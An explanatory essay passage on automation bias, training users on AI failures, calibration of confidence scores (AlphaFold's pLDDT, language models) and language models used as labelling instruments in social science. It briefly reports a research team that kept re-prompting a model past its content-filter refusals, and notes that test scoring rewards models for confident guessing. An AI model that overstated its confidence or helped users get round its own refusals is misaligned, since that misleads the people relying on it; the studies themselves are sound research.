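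The problem also appears with a real AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used an AI that had performed well on its own test images but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital. They showed its results to 94 qualified and student radiographers, who take X-rays. The feedback generally made them more accurate, but not when it was wrong, and it did not help students on the examinations that showed disease or injury.

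People may follow bad advice from any source they respect, so teaching users about a machine's weaknesses may address only part of the problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. Dratsch told RSNA that it could help to teach users how the system reasons and to make them feel accountable for their own decisions. However, trainers can teach little about how an opaque tool reasons, so they have to rely on examples of its errors.

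### Warnings compared with experience

The simplest training is a warning that the tool can fail. In a series of experiments, psychologists in Berlin compared such a warning with letting people experience a failure. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within safe limits. An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and recent trends, but they had two other small tasks at the same time.

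Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 students and later excluded one. Everyone first learned to find faults by hand. The researchers then introduced a diagnostic aid, warned everyone that it might fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly throughout training for half of the students but missed two of ten faults for the other half. The experimenter's feedback after each practice run ensured that the second group noticed the misses.

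In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training, so the benefit of the training was that students learned this before an error could do damage.

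The aid failed differently on the final fault, raising the alarm but naming the wrong cause. Seventy-four percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. This comparison is weak because, by then, the students who had only been warned had also experienced two misses in the test.

The students' behaviour during the first nine faults is better evidence. While the aid reported no problem, those who had experienced misses made 19 checks a minute and the others made 14. But when the aid gave a diagnosis, both groups looked at only about 60% of the information they needed to verify it. Experiencing misses had made students less willing to assume there was no fault when the aid reported none, but it had not made them more willing to question a diagnosis.

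A companion experiment from 2008, also with 24 people, exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead. They checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received the warning. According to Bahner and colleagues, exploratory data from this line of work showed no extra checking when the aid reported no problem. In each experiment, trainees seem to have applied what they learned only to the function they had seen fail.

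Lee and See would call this high functional specificity. It is partly good, because a user who stopped trusting the whole tool after one function failed would throw away useful output. But it also means training has to cover each kind of failure. A radiologist who has practised rejecting false marks may be no better at finding nodules the software leaves unmarked. A failure list helps by showing which kinds the training has left out.

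### How long the lesson lasts

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment with 88 students and a similar aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave everyone either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one at the end.

Of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier error, nine (20%) followed this final one, compared with two (4.5%) of the 44 who had. The length of the run of correct diagnoses made no clear difference. Because only 11 students followed the error, the size of the benefit from seeing an earlier one is uncertain, but the effect is in the same direction as in the earlier experiments.

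After an early failure, students' stated trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not slip back as trust returned. On average they looked at 97% of the relevant information, compared with 92% for students who had not yet seen a failure, without taking measurably longer. Asking users how much they trust a tool may therefore be a poor way to tell whether training has worked. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, so the experiment cannot show whether careful checking survives months of routine work.

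More checking would not have prevented all the errors. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the information that would have exposed it, but five had looked at all of it. When the researchers questioned these five immediately afterwards, four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it had been far too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The fifth student remembered the contrary evidence but followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason.

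A hospital that records only whether staff opened the original image would count those five as careful users. Trainers could instead ask users to say what they expect to find before they look, or to report the value they found. The Berlin experiments tested neither method, but both would make it harder to click through the evidence without taking it in.

The students could also check the tool's answers because they had learned to diagnose faults by hand. Reichenbach and colleagues accepted only those who passed a test of this skill. Users who cannot do a task without the tool may not recognise a wrong answer even when they study it carefully.

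That skill may fade once doctors rely on the tool. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of examinations done without AI. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out a change in patients or some other trend as the cause. If the loss of skill is real, staff will need regular practice without the AI as well as training on its failures.

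### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Dietrich Manzey, who took part in the Berlin experiments, reviewed the wider evidence with Raja Parasuraman in 2010. Their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is consistent with the experiments, in which experiencing a failure reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Two of the 44 students who had already experienced a failure still followed the next wrong diagnosis. Every student in both experiments had also heard that the aid could fail, and many followed it anyway, which fits the review's conclusion about instructions.

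The review also finds that people stop monitoring automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome this. Training a radiologist on where to look for a tool's errors will therefore probably help less when a long list of unread scans leaves little time to check.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

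Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over six cases, and both groups were offered sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT's advice, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

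All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial measured how much bias remained after training but not how much the training had removed. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points from the same errors, the course prevented almost half of that loss. If they would also have lost 14 points, it prevented none. To find out, researchers would have to assign physicians at random to take the course or not, and then give some in each group flawed advice.

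The course was also general, judging by its description. The students in Berlin experienced the kind of failure they would later face, on the same aid. Lessons on how language models work and how to question them are closer to the warnings that proved insufficient in the Berlin experiments. Practice on ChatGPT's actual diagnostic mistakes might have protected the physicians better.

A fair test would also have to measure how often physicians reject sound advice. Training that made them reject all advice would have protected them from the three flawed recommendations but deprived them of the sound ones.

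### Why users need to learn the right answer

Experience with a tool teaches users little unless they find out when it was wrong. Quiz players find out quickly. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players who competed in teams alongside AI agents. At first, the players knew the 16 agents only by nickname, but during the games they could see which ones answered correctly. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw suggestions from two agents and then chose a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. A random choice between the two agents' suggestions would have been right 59% of the time.

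The teams rarely misjudged when to rely on the agents. They failed to adopt an agent's right answer 3.9% of the time when their own was wrong, and gave up their own right answer for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. They also got better at choosing between the agents. When the two disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% by the end. Part of this improvement may have another cause, because the topics changed between rounds and no group played without feedback.

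Even with quick feedback, the players misjudged some situations badly. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time, although the overall rate of underreliance was low.

Teams also had trouble judging when to mute an agent. On questions where the agents could answer on their own, teams could mute one for the rest of the game. One team did so immediately after its agent answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ. In hindsight, 73% of the decisions to mute came too late, when teams may already have lost points to wrong answers. Those that came too early were early by about ten questions on average, in games of 20 questions.

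In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of telling users about a model's limits without ever showing them the right answers. They recruited 418 members of the British public to judge an AI that classifies skin lesions as harmless or as melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One group received only a basic introduction. Three others saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain predictions or both. A fifth group also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's result for the same lesion. Each participant then rated their trust in the AI's prediction in 15 cases.

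Showing participants the AI's limits had a small and inconsistent effect on how well their trust in these cases matched its performance. The examples had almost no effect, whether favourable or not. The researchers also found no improvement in participants' judgments over the 15 cases. Since nobody told participants which predictions were correct, it is hard to see how they could have improved.

The match between a person's trust and the AI's performance was much more strongly associated with which 15 cases the person saw than with the introduction. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. Part of the association may come from how the researchers measured the match. The AI's accuracy varied between sets of cases, so even if a person trusted every prediction equally, their trust would match its accuracy better on some sets than on others.

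The two studies differ in expertise as well as feedback, since the quiz players were experts in their game and the British participants were not doctors. Experts can sometimes notice a tool's errors without help. The radiographers in Rainey's study never learned the right diagnoses either, yet their trust in the poorly performing AI fell as they used it. But they could lose trust for good reasons only where their own judgment was sound, which is where they needed the AI least.

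Hospital work often gives slower and less complete feedback than a quiz. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff saw one alert at a time, which made the overall pattern hard to recognise. Missed cases were even harder to learn from because no alert drew attention to the model's failure.

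A department can supply this feedback itself by giving staff past cases with known outcomes and telling them after each one whether they and the tool were right. The set needs to include many failures, or staff would have to work through thousands of cases to see a few of each kind. But if half of the practice cases are failures, staff may conclude that the tool is wrong half the time and start to reject good advice. They need to use the practice set to learn what failures look like, and the department's own audits to learn how common failures are.

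### Misjudging how much a tool helps

Some effects of a tool stay hidden even from users who see every result. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, studied 16 experienced programmers working on open-source software and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. They misjudged the tool's usefulness, rather than the correctness of its output, because they could see how long a task had taken but not how long it would have taken without AI.

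The finding of a slowdown is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero change, but the true speedup is probably larger than these estimates, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part for the same reason. As people rely more on a tool, it becomes harder to find participants willing to work without it for comparison.

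By November 2026, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a METR analysis reported by AP (2026). The analysis, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have only part of the basis for the estimate.

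Most people still have to judge the benefit for themselves. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident both had overstated the gain.

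METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. They knew about the 2025 result, and METR leans towards thinking this made their estimates more realistic. But they may have corrected too far, or may do work in which AI helps less. The survey did not measure what any of them could have done without AI, so it cannot settle which explanation is right.

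## Confidence scores reported by the tool

Training can teach users which kinds of case a tool tends to get wrong. A confidence score can also estimate the chance of error in a particular case. The screening AI in Germany's PRAIM study used such a score to decide when to give no prediction. Many tools give an answer every time, and the user has to decide how far to trust a score of 90%.

### Calibration and discrimination

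A score has *probability calibration* if, among all outputs with a stated confidence of *q*, a share *q* is right:

P(right | confidence = *q*) = *q*

To test this, researchers collect outputs that they can mark as right or wrong, group them by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by group size:

error = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

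Suppose a tool gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

How much an expected calibration error of 0.10 matters depends on which confidence scores are wrong, as the rule for deciding when to check shows. Suppose a check costs 10 and catches 80% of errors, and a wrong answer costs 100. Checking an answer at 90% confidence then appears to be worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8, so a user who believes the score will skip the check. But 30% of these answers are wrong, so each of the 100 skipped checks was worth 24. If the tool had instead been right on 90 of 100 answers at 70% confidence, the expected calibration error would be the same, but the user would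 make 100 checks that were worth less than they cost.

Good calibration alone does not make a score useful. A tool that is right on 80 of every 100 answers and reports 80% confidence for all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its score gives the user no reason to check one answer before another. A second tool, equally accurate and also perfectly calibrated, reports 95% confidence for 80 of every 100 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% for the other 20, of which four are right. A user with time to check 20 of every 100 answers could examine 16 of the 20 errors by checking the second tool's low-scoring answers, but would examine only about four with the first tool, because the choice would be random. The second tool has better *discrimination*, meaning that its right answers tend to get higher scores than its wrong ones.

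The *Brier score* measures both properties together. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The first tool scores 0.16 and the second 0.07.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If answers given at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, a developer can relabel them as 70%, much as a laboratory corrects an analyser with a calibration curve. But relabelling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that received the same score.

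### How AlphaFold scores its own predictions

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has one of the best-studied confidence scores in science. The system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, which biologists call residues once they are linked in a chain. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predictions, too many to test by experiment, so biologists need to know which ones to doubt.

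For each residue, AlphaFold gives a score from 0 to 100 called *pLDDT*, short for predicted local distance difference test. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that the test compares a prediction with an experimental structure. For pairs of atoms that are close together in the experimental structure, it calculates the percentage of distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide), then averages the four percentages. If a prediction reproduces 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the distances around a residue at the four tolerances, that residue scores 77.5.

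A new protein has no experimental structure to compare the prediction with, so AlphaFold has to estimate this score. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. A small network predicts each residue's score from the main network's final internal values for that residue. The proteins used in training had known experimental structures, so the developers could calculate the real scores and adjust the small network to match them.

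A pLDDT of 90 therefore does not mean a 90% chance that the residue is in the right place. It is a forecast of a score, and it is calibrated if residues with a forecast of 90 average about 90 on the real test. Jumper and colleagues checked this on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data. The best-fitting line was

actual score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

which is very close to a perfect match on average. The correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT accounted for about 58% (0.76²) of the variation between chains. The score is informative, but it can still be well off for an individual protein.

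### What pLDDT does not measure

Because pLDDT measures only local distances, it cannot show whether distant parts of a protein are in the right positions relative to each other. Many proteins have compact units, called domains, joined by flexible links. The domains can each score above 90 even when the predicted angle between them is little more than a guess. In *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM*, Hryc and Baker (2022) compared 23 predicted chains with structures from electron microscopy. One chain from a ribosome, the cell's machinery for making proteins, had an average pLDDT of 92.8 but scored 0.47 out of 1 for how well its overall shape matched. Biologists usually take 0.5 as the minimum for two structures to have the same fold.

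AlphaFold has a separate score for relative position, the *predicted aligned error*. For each pair of residues, it estimates how far out of place one would be if someone lined up the predicted and true structures at the other. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review by Google DeepMind staff (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), describes a project to design new proteins that bind to a target. Selecting designs with a low predicted error between the two chains raised the success rate in the laboratory eight- to 30-fold.

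A protein can also have a high pLDDT but lack the predicted shape under the conditions a biologist cares about. The training page *pLDDT* from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that co-runs the database, gives the example of 4E-BP2, a protein that helps control how other proteins are made. AlphaFold confidently predicts a helix, but 4E-BP2 forms it only when bound to its partner and has no fixed shape alone. The bound structure was in AlphaFold's training data.

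Low scores are ambiguous too. A region may score below 50 because it has no fixed shape in nature, or because AlphaFold lacks the information to predict its shape.

### Blind tests

Developers who test their own system can choose favourable cases, even without meaning to. Since 1994, structural biology has had an outside test every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Experimenters tell the organisers about structures they have not yet published. The organisers release only the sequences, and research groups submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare these with the experimental results without knowing which group made each prediction.

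CASP is a form of proficiency testing whose reference values come from experiments that don't depend on AlphaFold's confidence score. At CASP14 in 2020, the median error of AlphaFold's predictions was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. This result persuaded many biologists to take the system seriously.

At CASP16 in 2024, at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly for each of the single domains, according to the abstract of the monomer assessment. Complexes of several proteins were much harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the targets were highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to their antigens, and that each group got only about a quarter of these right.

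CASP also tests confidence scores directly. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) describes contests in which groups estimate the accuracy of predicted structures, including at the surfaces where proteins meet, or choose the best from a large pool. Hospitals that send imaging AI results to the Assess-AI registry get no such independent check.

### AlphaFold against experimental maps

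CASP scores a prediction against a structure that researchers have built from their data, and that structure may contain mistakes. X-ray experiments on protein crystals produce a map of where the electrons are, and researchers fit a chain of atoms into it. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared 102 AlphaFold predictions directly with maps made without reference to the published structures. AlphaFold predictions had helped to produce the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

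The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the published structures. Where the two disagreed, the published structure usually fitted the data much better, which weakens the suggestion that AlphaFold's apparent errors are really experimenters' errors. Some predictions matched their maps very closely.

Terwilliger and colleagues also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its position in the published structure.

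| pLDDT | Median error | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The score clearly separates better from worse predictions. But one in ten residues in the highest-scoring group was off by more than 2 Å, enough to mislead someone fitting a drug molecule into the protein. Natural flexibility explains only part of this, because only 5% of residues differed by that much when the same protein was crystallised in two different ways.

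Residues with a pLDDT above 90 made up 86% of the sample, so they included most of the large errors. The percentages imply that about 13% of all residues were off by more than 2 Å, and that about two-thirds of these scored above 90. A biologist who checked only low-scoring residues would have missed that two-thirds. The proportions would be different for human proteins in general, because only 36% of their residues score above 90.

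The side chains, which stick out from the protein's backbone and often do its chemical work, were less reliable. Among residues scoring at least 70, 20% had side chains that differed substantially from the published structure, and 7% had side chains that clearly contradicted the maps, so the share in the wrong position was between 7% and 20%. The rate of clear contradictions was also 7% (53 of 733) among residues that the original researchers had singled out for discussion.

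Terwilliger and colleagues conclude that biologists should treat predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirm important details by experiment, especially where the protein binds something that AlphaFold did not model. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a case in which AlphaFold predicted that the protein midnolin binds a particular strand of the proteins it helps to destroy. Researchers altered or deleted that strand in several of those proteins, and midnolin no longer bound to them. The researchers had used the prediction to choose the experiment, and once they had the result, they no longer needed to rely on the prediction's confidence score.

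### Low scores that hide good predictions, and high scores for bad ones

Biologists often discard residues with a pLDDT below 70. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, show that this can throw away useful predictions. They sorted low-scoring regions by how tightly the atoms pack together and how often the geometry breaks the usual rules for proteins. Some are wide, empty loops that they call "barbed wire", whose coordinates have no predictive value. Others look like properly folded protein, and several of these closely matched experimental structures.

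Nobody knows how often the predictions for such regions are right. Williams and colleagues found 551 human predictions with a long stretch of this kind, but only 35 had an experimental structure that covered a significant part of a low-scoring region. The score is hardest to check where users most need to know what it means, because proteins that are hard for AlphaFold to predict also tend to be hard to study in the laboratory.

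The opposite error, a high score for a wrong prediction, is more dangerous because it discourages checking. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) examined AlphaFold's predictions for whole organisms. Across 49 species, 30% to 40% of residues scored below 70. But some predictions with high scores contained structures that are very unlikely in nature, such as helices hundreds of residues long with sharp bends. AlphaFold often predicts these helices in regions that have no fixed shape. They can score highly because pLDDT measures only whether each small piece looks normal.

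Sarti and Cazals built a second score based on how many neighbours each residue has. In 3,711 of 23,393 human predictions (15.8%), at least a tenth of the residues had a high pLDDT but a low score on their measure. Two standard programs that check the angles between atoms flagged few of these structures. These disagreements are not proven errors, and the new score still needs testing against newly solved structures. It is still a second check that takes little computation and uses different information from pLDDT.

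### Newer models

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, is more accurate than its predecessor, especially for complexes of several proteins, but its confidence scores have not improved in every respect. *Folding the unfoldable 2* tested three systems on sequences that databases had wrongly listed as proteins. For sequences of up to 50 amino acids, the average pLDDT was 81 with AlphaFold 3, 71 with AlphaFold 2 and 56 with ESMFold. Because these sequences are not real proteins, an AlphaFold 3 score of 80 on a very short sequence is weak evidence that it folds into anything.

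Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) ran a harsher test in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*. They replaced a growing share of the amino acids in 200 proteins with ones likely to wreck the structure. With 20% replaced, AlphaFold 3's average confidence was 0.62, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a good prediction. Single-chain proteins kept the same predicted fold on average even with 40% replaced. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so some may have kept their shape, but it is very unlikely that most did. A biologist should not treat high confidence as evidence that a mutation is harmless.

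They also tested how well the systems choose among their own predictions. Users commonly generate five structures for a protein and keep the one with the highest confidence score. AlphaFold 3's top choice was the most accurate of the five about 25% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from a random choice. The average loss of accuracy was small because the five structures were usually similar. The score was much more informative across different proteins, where its correlation with accuracy was 0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for complexes. It can therefore help a biologist decide which proteins' predicted structures to trust, but it gives little help in choosing among several predictions for the same protein.

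Confidence was also higher for proteins that resembled a structure in the training data. Feldman and colleagues take this as a sign that the score partly measures familiarity. That isn't necessarily a fault, since predictions may be more accurate for familiar shapes. It becomes a fault when a protein looks familiar but behaves differently, as the mutated ones probably would.

Users can get much more from these scores by choosing the score that fits their question. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* tested Boltz, a system similar to AlphaFold 3, on a family of receptors that many drugs act on. When Boltz's score for the contact between drug and receptor was above 0.95, the drug was in the right position in more than 75% of cases. The receptor's pLDDT was almost useless for judging the drug's position. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores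 for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) fit a rising curve to cases with known answers to convert AlphaFold's scores for contacts between proteins into probabilities that the predicted contact reaches a set quality. A biologist can use a probability directly to decide whether an experiment is worth its cost, which is difficult with a raw score.

### Language models

One way to get a measure of confidence from a language model is to use the probabilities it calculates for each possible next word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. This works less well for longer answers, because a model may divide its probability among ten wordings of the same correct fact, or give a high probability to every word in a fluent sentence except the wrong one.

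The other way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. The model generates its reply, such as "90% sure", as it does any other text, and the stated figure may not match the underlying probabilities or the model's accuracy.

Training can damage calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the expected calibration error of the model's answer probabilities on a set of multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after the final training that turned it into an assistant. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute confident wrong answers partly to how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that admits doubt.

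"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with a chance *p* of being right would then score *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average by answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. This would reward a model for abstaining when it is likely to be wrong, but only if developers cared about the new scores as much as the old ones.

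Even a model with well-calibrated probabilities can mislead a reader who sees only its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to that confidence, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

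Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the calibration figures may not hold for current ones. The effect of wording is more likely to last because it depends on how readers respond. Most users see no confidence score and can judge a model's confidence only by the tone of its answer, which can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

A laboratory can use its own questions to test a model's stated confidence. If 100 answers at 90% confidence each have a 90% chance of being right, the measured accuracy will usually fall between 84% and 96%. An accuracy of 70% would be clear evidence of overconfidence. The laboratory needs questions like those it will ask in practice, and it has to repeat the test when the model changes. Researchers who use models to label data also need a hand-checked sample, because they cannot correct the labels from stated confidence alone.

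### An over-cautious AI that improved people's calibration

To overrule a tool sensibly, users also need to know how often they themselves are right. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether people can learn this by watching an AI image classifier.

The researchers recruited 300 American adults online and showed them pictures of white blood cells. Some of the cells were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Participants estimated the probability that each cell was a blast. They judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one, then judged another 100 and saw the AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 cells without feedback or AI predictions.

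Three groups of 100 people saw predictions from an AI that they knew was right about 94% of the time. The groups differed only in the form these predictions took. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious because the AI had learned from the averaged judgments of human annotators. Another saw corrected probabilities that matched the AI's accuracy, so most were close to 0% or 100%. The last group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

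At the start, participants were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of their answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. Only the group that saw the over-cautious AI became better calibrated. Its expected calibration error fell by about 0.046, while the error in the other two groups barely changed. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

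People probably adopted the AI's general level of certainty. The well-calibrated AI's near-certainty was justified, but participants who copied it would have been wrong far more often than the AI. The cautious AI happened to show a level of doubt much closer to what participants' own skill justified. A further analysis suggested that participants who saw the cautious AI had mostly become less certain overall. They did not learn which cells were difficult, and their discrimination improved slightly, but not clearly more than that of the other two groups.

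This gives developers a reason to build separate displays for work and training. A radiologist deciding whether to act on a finding needs to know the AI's real chance of being right, and a falsely cautious score would lead to needless checks. A trainee might learn more from a toned-down score, if the program clearly labels it as a teaching aid and keeps the real one available. The researchers say their result does not justify secretly misreporting an AI's uncertainty.

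The right amount of caution would also depend on the learner. Overconfident novices gain from a cautious example, but the same example could make an expert who already doubts their own judgment too much less willing to overrule a faulty tool. The experiment tested only novices on one task and measured their calibration within the same session, so it cannot show whether the benefit lasts or whether experts would gain anything. Trainees would probably need feedback on their own mistakes, as well as the AI's scores, to learn which cases deserve more doubt.

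## Language models as measuring instruments

Social scientists often need to count texts of a certain kind, such as hostile posts or news reports that credit the government with good news. They used to pay students or online workers to label each text. Many now use a language model instead, which makes the model a measuring instrument that turns a text into a value by steps the researcher cannot follow. The researcher can still check the model by having a person read and label the same texts.

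### From a text to a number

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The researcher defines "right-wing", writes a prompt, picks a model and sets its temperature, which controls how random its replies are. A program then turns each reply into a label, and the researcher runs a statistical test on the labels. Different researchers could reasonably make different choices at every step.

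Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept, in a total of 50 tasks. For 29 of the tasks, the researchers did not define the concept beyond a word or short phrase. One prompt asked only whether a post was offensive. Researchers also have to decide how to handle refusals. One team discarded posts that set off the model's content filter, and another kept prompting the model until it gave a number. If the most hostile posts are the most likely to trigger a refusal, discarding them makes the full set of posts seem less hostile than it is.

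The papers reported no check of the labels for eight of the 50 tasks. For most of the others, they compared the labels with human labels or another program's, but some of the samples were tiny, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. If 2% of posts belong to a category, a sample of 50 contains one example on average, which is too few to estimate how well the model recognises that category.

### How often the conclusion changes

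*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how these choices affect research findings. The team collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, all with human labels, and had 18 models label the texts using several plausible prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each that a category was more common in one group of texts than in another. They ran every test once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

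| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B (a very small model) | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False difference | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed difference | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Reversed difference | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference, so for GPT-4o it is (26 + 32 + 4) / 2 = 31%. The other large models did about as well. The risk varied by task, from 5% for spotting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size was within 10% of the true size in only 2.7% of cases.

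A researcher who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the right combination of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant one. For 68% of the hypotheses where the labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed it. Readers would see only the combination the researcher reported.

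Many of the errors in the 31% were borderline cases, in which a result that is just significant with human labels can lose significance after a trivial change. Errors also occurred where the evidence was clear-cut. When Baumann and colleagues tested the hypotheses using only 1,000 of the human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong by the same measure, which is a fairer baseline for the 31% than zero. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by a keyword, and researchers may not care about many of those splits. However, the team removed texts on which human labellers disagreed, which probably made the models' task easier than it would be in practice.

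### Why accurate labels can give wrong answers

In one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. A comparison between groups depends on how many errors there are and how they are distributed across the groups.

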